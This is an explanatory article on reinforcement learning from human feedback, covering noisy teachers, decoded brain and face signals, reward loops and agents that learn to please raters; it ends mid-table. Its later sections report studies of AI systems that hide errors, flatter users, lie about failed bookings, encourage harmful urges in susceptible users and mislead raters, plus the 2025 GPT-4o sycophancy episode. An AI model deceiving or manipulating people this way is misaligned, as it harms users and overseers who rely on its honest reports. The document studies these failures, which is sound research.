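A low overall error rate can hide states in which the teacher is usually wrong. Suppose a robot visits 100 states equally often and can take two actions in each. Its teacher presses the wrong button 70% of the time in ten of these states and about 3% of the time in the rest. She is wrong about 10% of the time overall, yet with enough presses the robot learns the wrong action in all ten states.

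An agent that adds up future feedback can go wrong even if the teacher is right more often than wrong in every situation. Suppose a hospital robot can reach a ward by either of two corridors. Patients are asleep along the right-hand one, so the teacher presses "good" if the robot turns left and "bad" if it turns right. The robot then takes four steps along the corridor it chose, and the teacher means to press "good" for each. She makes no mistakes at the turn or in the right-hand corridor, but the left-hand one is dim, and she presses the wrong button there 40% of the time.

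Praise in the dim corridor averages 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.9, the four steps have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 3.10. Turning left is worth 1 + 0.2 × 3.10 = 1.62, and turning right is worth −1 + 3.10 = 2.10. The robot therefore maximizes its learning objective by turning right, which wakes the patients. With correct feedback, turning left would have been worth 4.10. A myopic robot would turn left in either case, because it would consider only the press at the turn.

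Teachers can be unreliable in particular states because they have little experience of them. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) studied this with artificial trainers in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*. A simulated robot had to wipe a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way, and could do so by a shorter or a longer route. They first let 100 agents learn the task alone, then used some of them to advise new learners on which action to take next. A "specialist" that almost always took the shorter route had collected the most reward in its own training, while a "polymath" that had explored both routes about equally had collected much less. Yet the polymath's learners improved faster and ended up with more reward than the specialist's, because the specialist had never visited some of the states and its advice there was of little use.

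### Why more advice does not make up for bad advice

Cruz and colleagues also varied how often the trainer gave advice, how often the advice was right (its consistency) and how often the learner followed it. Throughout, the learner received a correct environment reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for a failure such as trying to pick something up with a full hand, and −0.01 for every other step.

With advice on a quarter of the steps and 75% consistency, the learner did no better than one without a trainer. Perfectly consistent advice helped a great deal, even when the learner followed only a quarter of it. Most of the improvement came between 80% consistency, where the learner did about as well as it would have alone, and 95%, where it did nearly as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often made little difference when the advice was good, but tended to lower the reward at 75% consistency.

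The effect of wrong feedback depends on how the learner uses it. If an agent averages many judgements of an action before it settles on a policy, a single mistake has little effect, so a teacher who is right 75% of the time is quite a good one and more feedback always helps. Cruz and colleagues' learner instead carried out each piece of advice immediately, and a wrong action often ended the run in failure. If a learner obeys advice at every step, and the advice is right 75% of the time, its chance of getting through ten steps without a wrong instruction is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. At 95% consistency, the chance is 60%. More frequent advice gives the trainer more chances to ruin a run, which is why learners with a poor trainer did better if they ignored most of its advice.

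Researchers have not agreed on how often a teacher should give feedback, even when the feedback is mostly right. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) trained simulated robot arms to reach targets. The teacher made the arm undo moves that took it further from the target. They concluded that the best frequency changes as the agent improves and depends on how hard the task is. Their agents also had a true reward to learn from.

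### Feedback decoded from faces

Some systems read feedback from the teacher's face or brain, so that she does not have to press anything. A program called a decoder then has to turn the signal into praise or blame, and it makes mistakes of its own. If the teacher is wrong with probability $p_t$ and the decoder reverses her feedback with probability $p_d$, independently, the average becomes

$$(1-2p_t)(1-2p_d)f$$

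If a teacher is wrong 10% of the time and a decoder is independently wrong 25% of the time, their combined error rate is 30%, because (1 − 2 × 0.1) × (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 = 1 − 2 × 0.3. By Hoeffding's bound, the agent then needs 38 signals per judgement, instead of the 10 it would need with the teacher's errors alone.

In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small robot car to find its way through a real maze, using a camera to capture feedback from a person's face. The software counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The car still learned the maze. But it also received an environment reward, and the program steadily reduced the weight of the human feedback, so the demonstration does not show that the car could have learned from faces alone.

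Guangliang Li and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing that in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They filmed the faces of visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam who were using key presses to train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. After exclusions, 498 trainers remained. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from a two-second clip, whether a person who wasn't in its training data was pressing "good" or "bad".

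The network was right 66% of the time for visitors with no special instructions, and 78% of the time for visitors whom the experimenters had asked to use facial expressions as well and who could see how their friends' agents were doing. It misclassified praise and blame at slightly different rates. In the first group it got 38% of praise and 31% of blame wrong, which gives an average signal of $0.31f - 0.07$. In the second group the rates were 21% and 25%, which gives $0.54f + 0.04$. The constants are small, and most of the damage comes from the weaker signal.

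To see what an agent could learn from this, Guangliang Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions, replacing each key press with the network's guess. In the three groups with accuracies of 66% to 73%, the agents did only a little better than with random feedback. In the best group, they scored around 10 points, compared with about 20 when every press was decoded correctly. Accuracy well above chance was not enough for the agents to learn well in sessions of at most 15 minutes. Live use would be harder, because the replay used only moments when the person had pressed a key. A decoder running continuously would also have to distinguish smiles related to the agent from unrelated ones.

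### Feedback decoded from brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the *error-related potential*, which scalp electrodes can detect. The response is involuntary, so a person can give feedback just by watching. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 articles, all on laboratory work, and found average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. In the studies at the top of that range, a robot learned which action each of a person's gestures called for, using the error potentials as its reward. The robot tended to learn better when the software detected the potentials better, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

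A designer needs to know a decoder's error rates for praise and blame separately, because overall accuracy can be misleading. In most of the reviewed studies, the robot made deliberate mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. A decoder that always output "no mistake" would be right 65% to 80% of the time in such a study but give the agent no information. In the terms used above, it would reverse none of the praise and all of the blame, so the average signal would be $0f + 1$.

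These rates can also change during a session. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one study in which the potentials weakened when people did mental arithmetic at the same time, and another in which they weakened as people got bored. If the decoder then misses more mistakes, it will report more blame as praise when the teacher is busy or bored.

Most of the experiments add the decoded signal to an environment reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles. The brain signals came from recordings of twelve people watching a real robot, and decoding accuracy was typically 70% to 90%. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test runs, compared with 54% when a detailed hand-written reward replaced the brain signal and 0% with only the basic reward for success and penalty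 for collisions.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same kind of task and varied the weight of the brain signal. The success rate was 22% without the signal, rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3 and fell to 14% at 0.5. They suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's errors and makes the arm too cautious; the arm also had the fewest collisions at 0.5. Results varied too much between runs to locate the best weight precisely, and in Kim's thesis the highest weight tried, 0.7, had worked best.

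The two works also turn the decoder's output into a reward differently. The thesis uses 1 minus the estimated probability of an error, so the reward is never negative. Kim and colleagues use 0.5 minus that probability. Before weighting, the two rewards differ by a constant 0.5 per step, which is harmless if all runs have the same length. If success ends the run, the thesis formula rewards the robot for taking longer, as in the corridor example. Neither work compares the two formulas directly.

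*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, July 2026) measured what happens when a decoder gets worse. The experiment used near-infrared recordings of blood flow in the brains of 21 people who watched or steered a robot arm as it fetched a block. The decoder's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 at best, was between 0.67 and 0.72 for telling good actions from bad, and fell to between 0.47 and 0.50 with three grades of action.

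Adding the decoded signal to the environment reward gave little or no improvement, but using it to adjust the agent's estimates of its actions' value clearly helped. When Santaniello and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the decoder's outputs, this benefit shrank, and they conclude that it came from the brain signal. However, reversing half the outputs removes all information from a two-way signal, and agents given that signal still did about as well as agents with the three-grade decoder. In the watching task, the three-grade agents had mostly beaten agents without any brain signal, so some of the improvement may have come from the adjustment procedure itself.

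## Why can generous praise keep an agent from its goal?

An agent that adds up future praise may do better by never reaching its goal if its teacher praises it along the way and the praise stops when it arrives. The corridor robot ended up stepping back and forth in front of the door because its teacher sometimes pressed "good" when she should have pressed "bad". Experiments with real teachers show that such loops are common and can arise even when every press is correct.

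### How much people praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.75. The teachers could send it any reward from −1 to +1 at any time by dragging the mouse.

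On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most teachers praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making most of its mistakes, so good performance alone doesn't explain the high share of praise. Knox and Stone, citing a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, put the number of these teachers at 16 out of 18.

Some teachers said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped using punishment because a Q-learning agent does not visibly react to a single bad reward, so punishment seemed to have no effect. They did not test either explanation.

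The teachers also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and the instructions described this as feedback. But 15 of the 18 teachers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The software treated each hint as a reward for what had just happened, such as Sophie putting the spoon back on the shelf. All but one of the teachers still managed to teach the task.

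Knox and Stone found the same preference for praise in their own earlier data. They added up the positive and negative rewards from 27 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained them in Mountain Car. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

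### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

Suppose a mail robot has to get from the lift to the post room, three steps away. Its teacher gives +1 for each of the first two steps and +10 for entering the post room, which ends the run. After the second step, the robot can instead turn into a side corridor that leads back to the lift in two steps. The teacher generously gives +1 for the turn, because the robot is still moving, and −1 when it arrives back at the lift.

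From the lift, going to the post room is worth

$$1 + \gamma + 10\gamma^2$$

One lap of the loop pays +1, +1, +1 and −1. Going round for ever is worth

$$\frac{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 - \gamma^3}{1 - \gamma^4}$$

The numerator is the value of one lap, and dividing by $1 - \gamma^4$ adds the discounted value of all later laps.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Going to the post room | 10.0 | 11.8 |
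| Going round for ever | 5.8 | 50.8 |

The robot delivers the mail at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 but circles forever at γ = 0.99, with the switch at about 0.95. The teacher could fix this with a bigger reward for arriving, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to be about 50 instead of 10. At γ = 1 no finite reward is enough, because the rewards for circling add up to infinity.

A loop with an average reward of $c$ per step is worth roughly $c/(1-\gamma)$ when γ is close to 1. The average here is only 0.5, but that is enough because a far-sighted robot counts about a hundred steps of it. The generous press in the side corridor is decisive. If the teacher had punished the wrong turn, the rewards for a lap would have been +1, +1, −1 and −1, and circling forever would have been worth only about 1.

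### Experiments with the discount factor

Researchers usually pair programmed rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 or more. Knox and Stone noticed that researchers working with human reward had tended to choose lower ones, without remarking on it. Cobot used 0.7, Sophie 0.75 and TAMER 0. One project had used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13% of its value. Knox and Stone suspected that higher discount factors led agents into loops.

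They began with the reward models that 19 people had trained with TAMER in Mountain Car. They froze each model and let a new agent learn from it at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. Each agent had 4,000 runs, and a run ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top in time in the last 500 runs. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19. These agents were succeeding at the algorithm's objective, which was to maximize predicted human reward. With every model, the agent collected more of that reward per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, and for discount factors below 1, the reward generally rose as performance on the task fell. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each kept circling through much the same states. Many agents had done well early in training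 and then got worse, presumably once they discovered a loop.

But the 19 people had trained a myopic agent, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment, first reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), in which each person trained an agent that already used the discount factor being tested. People recruited online taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps, and the frog took a step about every 0.8 seconds. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

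The agent in this experiment, VI-TAMER, learns a model of the teacher's feedback in the same way as TAMER, but it uses the model to plan ahead. It knows the map of the maze. About 40 times per step, it goes through every square $s$ and updates the square's value:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the reward model, as before, and $s'$ is the square that action $a$ leads to. This standard method, *value iteration*, keeps the frog's behaviour close to optimal for the feedback it has received so far. So if the frog fails to reach the water, the likely cause is the learning objective rather than poor planning.

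After exclusions, there were 10 people in the group with a discount factor of γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44). The trend is clear, but the groups were too small to identify a precise threshold.

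Within each group, the agents that never reached the water had received more praise relative to punishment than the agents that did. Positive circuits can explain this result, which would otherwise be puzzling because one would expect the more successful agents to receive more praise.

Some teachers seem to have adapted. At γ = 0, all ten teachers gave more praise than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment. One teacher in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key: "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

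This was rarely enough to remove the loops. The maze is small enough that Knox and Stone could search every learned reward model for positive circuits, a check that a designer could also make before relying on an agent. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. (An overview earlier in the article gives 86.6%, which does not match the count.) An agent that maximised the undiscounted sum of reward from any of these 35 models would never go to the water. Even among the teachers who mostly punished, half left a positive circuit. The seven teachers who left none all gave less than 0.63 units of praise per unit of punishment.

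A similar problem can occur when people compare behaviours instead of pressing buttons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a delivery game in which an agent with a poorly learned reward function could keep the game from ever ending. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0.999 to keep the scores finite, but a value that high does little to discourage looping.

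### What teachers mean by praise

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would avoid these loops if they understood that the learner was after rewards. The learners were simulated dogs, which most people would expect to like treats.

Their garden is a three-by-three grid. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are flower beds. The dog should go up twice and then right twice to reach the house.

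The dog can also go up twice, right, down into the flowers, down again, and left to its starting point. Suppose the teacher judges every step correctly, giving +1 for a right move and −1 for a wrong one. She praises the first three steps, punishes the next two, which go into and through the flowers, and praises the last because it correctly leaves the flower bed. Each lap therefore brings four praises and two punishments. At γ = 0.9, repeating this loop forever is worth about 4.1, while going straight to the house is worth 3.4. At γ = 0.99, the values are 34.0 and 3.9. So even feedback with no mistakes can keep a far-sighted dog from going to the house.

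In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, that together covered every possible step in the garden. The scale ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The total feedback for the six-step loop averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. About nine in ten said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so most of them believed a dog would accept some scolding in return for more praise, as in the feedback they gave.

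Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 teachers' patterns of feedback by similarity and found two groups of 17, with five people left over. One group praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other used what Ho and colleagues call "state training", praising any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punishing steps into the flowers. A dog can exploit this by walking back and forth on the path. Most of these 17 teachers had understood the task, since 12 had mentioned the house when they described it beforehand. Only one of the 39 gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog.

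In the second experiment, people gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, but the rewards stayed positive. The 37 teachers each taught the same dog over eight "game days", believing that it was responding to them, although it followed a script. The dog got better over five days, performed perfectly on the next two, and walked the six-step loop on the eighth. The loop earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 teachers gave it a positive total.

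Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed these two experiments and added several more in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They report that feedback in the first experiment averaged −0.03 over all moves. Too much praise makes loops more likely, but these teachers created loops even though their praise and punishment nearly balanced overall.

In a test with 80 new people, the type of reward made no clear difference. Of the 40 who could choose only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, 36 created a positive circuit. So did 35 of the 40 who could only praise or scold. In another experiment, 41 people saw the dog perform perfectly for seven days instead of two. The six-step loop then earned an average of only +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Teachers praise less if the pupil keeps doing well, but the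 change is slow, and they were still rewarding the steps along the path at the end.

In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the learners actually responded to feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence of which behaviour the teacher had in mind. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished mistakes could train all six. Human teachers got all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to finish the task. The reward maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting praise. Their teachers saw this happen but did not cut their praise for steps along the path any more than the other teachers did. The pattern was the same when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

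Learners that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach. People had less success teaching algorithms that planned ahead using a map than algorithms that learned by trial and error, which more often settled on the correct route before discovering the loop.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. A teacher gives a dog a treat to tell it "that was right", and she expects it to work out what she wants, not to calculate how to get the most treats. If they are right, a teacher who creates a positive circuit has not necessarily made an error. The agent goes wrong by adding up her judgements as if they were amounts of reward, so some algorithms treat feedback as a judgement of the action instead. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020) report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that causes the recipient no loss to work as well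 as one that does, as long as it conveys the message.

The experiments show that people's feedback does not suit a reward maximiser, but they give weaker evidence of what people intend by it. A teacher who keeps praising a circling dog may be trying to communicate, or she may see the loop and not know which of her rewards is causing it. State training does not fit neatly with the idea that teachers are communicating, because praising the dog for walking away from the house sends a misleading message. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first, as a step towards the full task.

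Knox and Stone's teachers also adapted more than those in the 2019 study, since many switched to punishment when the agent was far-sighted. They may have had more chance to notice the problem because their sessions lasted up to 300 steps, compared with at most 100 in the garden. But in both studies, teachers could not be relied on to remove the loops.

### Making the agent myopic

The simplest remedy is to lower the discount factor. After its first two steps, a myopic mail robot compares +10 for the post room with +1 for the side corridor and delivers the mail. Praise on later laps does not affect its choice. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) also cites earlier research in which people found it easier to teach learners with small discount factors.

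As with TAMER, the drawback is that the teacher alone has to consider the later consequences of each action. The agent cannot find a better route than the one she has in mind, and in a situation unlike any she has judged, it has little basis for choosing an action.

A moderate discount factor still has this drawback on a long route. In the frog's maze, a reward of 10 for reaching the water comes on the 19th step. At the start, that reward is worth only 1.5 with γ = 0.9 and less than 0.02 with γ = 0.7, so the frog would still depend on praise along the way.

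Myopia does not help with state training either, because a dog that gets equal praise in both directions has no reason to prefer the steps that lead to the house.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

Another option is to keep the agent far-sighted but remove the penalty for finishing. Knox and Stone did this by making the maze a continuing task. Whenever the frog reached the water, the software put it back at the start, just as the experimenter carried the corridor robot back to square 1.

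If the mail robot goes back to the lift after each delivery, and the same run continues, delivering the mail again and again is worth

$$\frac{1 + \gamma + 10\gamma^2}{1 - \gamma^3}$$

At γ = 0.99 this is about 397, compared with 50.8 for the loop. The dog in the garden benefits too. If its teacher always gives +1 for a right move and −1 for a wrong one, a dog that repeatedly walks to the house earns +1 on every step, which is the maximum, so no loop can earn more.

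Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 20 to 23 people in each group after exclusions. Low discount factors no longer had an advantage. Agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Among discount factors below 1, successful teachers no longer gave less praise to more far-sighted agents. Knox and Stone describe this as the first case of an agent learning successfully from live human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

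They then tested whether the successful agents had learned more than the route. They started each agent from ten squares off the best route, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. In a second test, they blocked the best route two squares before the water, so the agent had to find a detour. Nine of the 19 did, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower discount factors. The comparison is imperfect because agents with different discount factors may have seen different parts of the maze during training. Still, it suggests that the far-sighted agents had learned something about where the goal was, which a myopic agent does not learn.

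Subtracting a constant from every reward could also remove positive circuits, by making each step's reward negative so that the agent hurries to finish. Knox and Stone reject this because the agent would then hurry towards any ending, good or bad. They tested the continuing version in a maze with a pit closer to the start than the water. With γ = 0.99, a significantly larger share of agents reached the water ten times in the continuing task than in the version where runs ended at the water or the pit (p < 0.0001).

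In a continuing task, the agent no longer loses future praise by reaching the goal, but it must still earn more per step by going there than by following any loop. If a teacher gives +1 for every step onto the path, whatever its direction, and +1 for entering the house, walking back and forth earns as much per step as going home. She has to give extra praise for arriving to make going home the better choice.

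### When the agent plans mostly around its current position

VI-TAMER works in the maze because it can update all 30 squares many times between steps. A robot in a real building has far too many possible states for that. Most practical algorithms mostly update states the agent has just visited or could soon reach, and Knox and Stone found that generous praise can then keep the agent from its goal again, even in a continuing task.

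A second version of the agent simulated routes of up to 40 steps from its current square and updated only the values along them. With γ = 0.99, it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the version that updated every square (from 19 and 22 people, respectively). It was also much less likely to reach the water ten times in a session (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone attribute the problem to all values starting at 0. When the teacher praises the frog near the start, the values of nearby squares rise above 0. Squares further away look worse because the frog has not updated their values, which are still 0. The frog therefore stays where it is, and its planning makes the nearby squares look even better. The teacher cannot praise the frog for being near the water until it gets there, and without that praise it has little reason to go.

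Making the task continuing gave this agent no clear overall advantage. It may have made good behaviour more stable. Of the agents that took the shortest route at least once in their first five trips, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing task, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic task. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Results in Mountain Car were similar. When Knox and Stone reused the 19 frozen reward models in a continuing version, with an algorithm that also focused on recently visited states, the car did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 up. At γ = 0.99 it took about 153 fewer steps per trip. But performance was still poor above 0.9. It was best at 0.7, where the car was only about 8 steps faster than a myopic one, and that difference was not statistically significant.

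Poor planning can help if the learning objective is bad enough. In the episodic version of the maze with the pit, the agent that planned only around its current position reached the water ten times more often than the one that updated every square (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that it was worse at finding the loops. They recommend a myopic agent for practical use and leave far-sighted learning in large tasks to future research.

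They considered giving unvisited squares high starting values so that the agent would explore them. But it would then spend a long time trying things the teacher had already punished, and she might conclude that it was not listening. Starting from an estimate of the average reward might be a compromise, but they did not test it.

Demonstrations may also help. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a TAMER agent that plans ahead and starts with a reward function learned from a person's demonstrations. At every discount factor tested, it learned the best policy in fewer steps than the same kind of agent without demonstrations, and the difference was largest at 0.99. A demonstration that reaches the goal could lead the agent there before it has received any praise nearby. But the teacher must be able to perform the task, which isn't necessary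 for giving praise and blame.

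## What happens when the agent learns to please the teacher?

An agent trained on human reward learns to do whatever earns approval, and people sometimes approve of behaviour that does not complete the task. If a teacher praises a convincing imitation as much as the completed task, the reward does not favour completing the task, and the agent will probably learn the imitation if it is easier to find. A blind spot that causes only occasional mistakes early in training can therefore determine the agent's final behaviour, because training makes the wrongly praised behaviour more common.

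The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball is an early example, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The agents in those experiments learned, as in RLHF, from a person's choices between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In the grasping task, however, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but they could do so only after someone had noticed the trick.

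### When hiding a failure pays

Lang and colleagues give a general account of what happens when the teacher sees only part of what the agent does. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the teacher values a successful installation at 5, not trying at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5, and a failure with a hidden error at −6, because it is harder to fix.

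The teacher cannot tell from an empty log whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks the probability of a hidden failure is $h$, she values an empty log at $-6h$. At $h = 0.5$ that value is −3, so she rates a hidden failure above a visible one, although the hidden failure is worse. The agent does best by suppressing errors whenever $h$ is below 5/6.

Lang and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever the policy that looks best to the teacher differs from the policy that is best. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which she overestimates the agent's behaviour, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

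$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = E^+ - E^-$$

The learned policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the left-hand side is larger. Either $E^+$ must have gone up or $E^-$ must have gone down. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation*. An example is hiding errors, which a trusting teacher encourages. The second is *overjustification*, in which the agent spends effort on proving that it did well, and a suspicious teacher encourages this. For instance, if a successful installation leaves no entry in the log and the teacher takes the missing entry to mean that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print long reports that she would rather not read.

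The theorem holds even if the agent intends none of this. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a teacher whose view depends only on what happened. If she also knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. In practice, she forms her estimates without knowing what training has taught the agent to hide.

In four small simulated tests, the ordinary method never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the teacher's beliefs found it in three, but it required exact knowledge of those beliefs.

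### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike a robot trained by one teacher, a chatbot gets feedback from many people. They usually judge a whole response at once, so the chatbot cannot collect praise by circling, as the frog in the maze did. Developers also combine human reward with other signals, and in April 2025 OpenAI got this balance wrong.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

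OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

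A small change in weights can be enough to make the flattering response win. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the users' signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest response wins by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering response wins by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, even though the main signal is as accurate as before. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

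It is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and neither post reports an experiment with that signal removed. The first post attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes thumbs data as a normal part of training, while the second presents the reward signal as new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, believed this was the first time the company had added such a reward, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

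OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so this one partly repeated the measure that training had just rewarded. OpenAI relied on these results and released the update, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

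By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even if user trials looked good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The first two measures would help the company catch a bad model after training it. The third addresses the reward itself, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click.

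### Pleasing the users who are easiest to please

A chatbot can also learn to treat users differently depending on what earns their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained on the results.

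One task closely resembled the software example. The user asked for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings to responses that mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

In another task, users told the chatbot about urges, such as to take drugs or steal. At first, all of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges. Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice instead, and left only a small group that still rewarded encouragement. Even when this group was 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and behaved properly with everyone else.

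Suppose a harmful response earns +1 from the 2% of users who are gullible and −1 from the rest. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, harmful responses average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and it learns to avoid them. If it can recognise the 2% from what they write, it can earn +1 from everybody by giving each group what it likes. Collecting feedback from more people therefore does not dilute this error the way it would dilute random mistakes. The chatbot did not need to be told explicitly that these users were gullible, since it could recognise them from other differences in how they presented themselves.

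This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked poorly. They mixed ordinary safety training data into each round, up to 75% of the total, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to spot.

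Williams and colleagues programmed the susceptible users to reward harmful responses, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, not how often real people give it. They argue that their results matter even if such users are rare, because a very small group was enough. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

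### Do raters approve more wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for such tricks with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, using a reward model learned from human judgements. They trained another to write short programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

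Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge responses from before and after this training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten, and both earned more for correct judgements. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and one on general preferences between chatbots.

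| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
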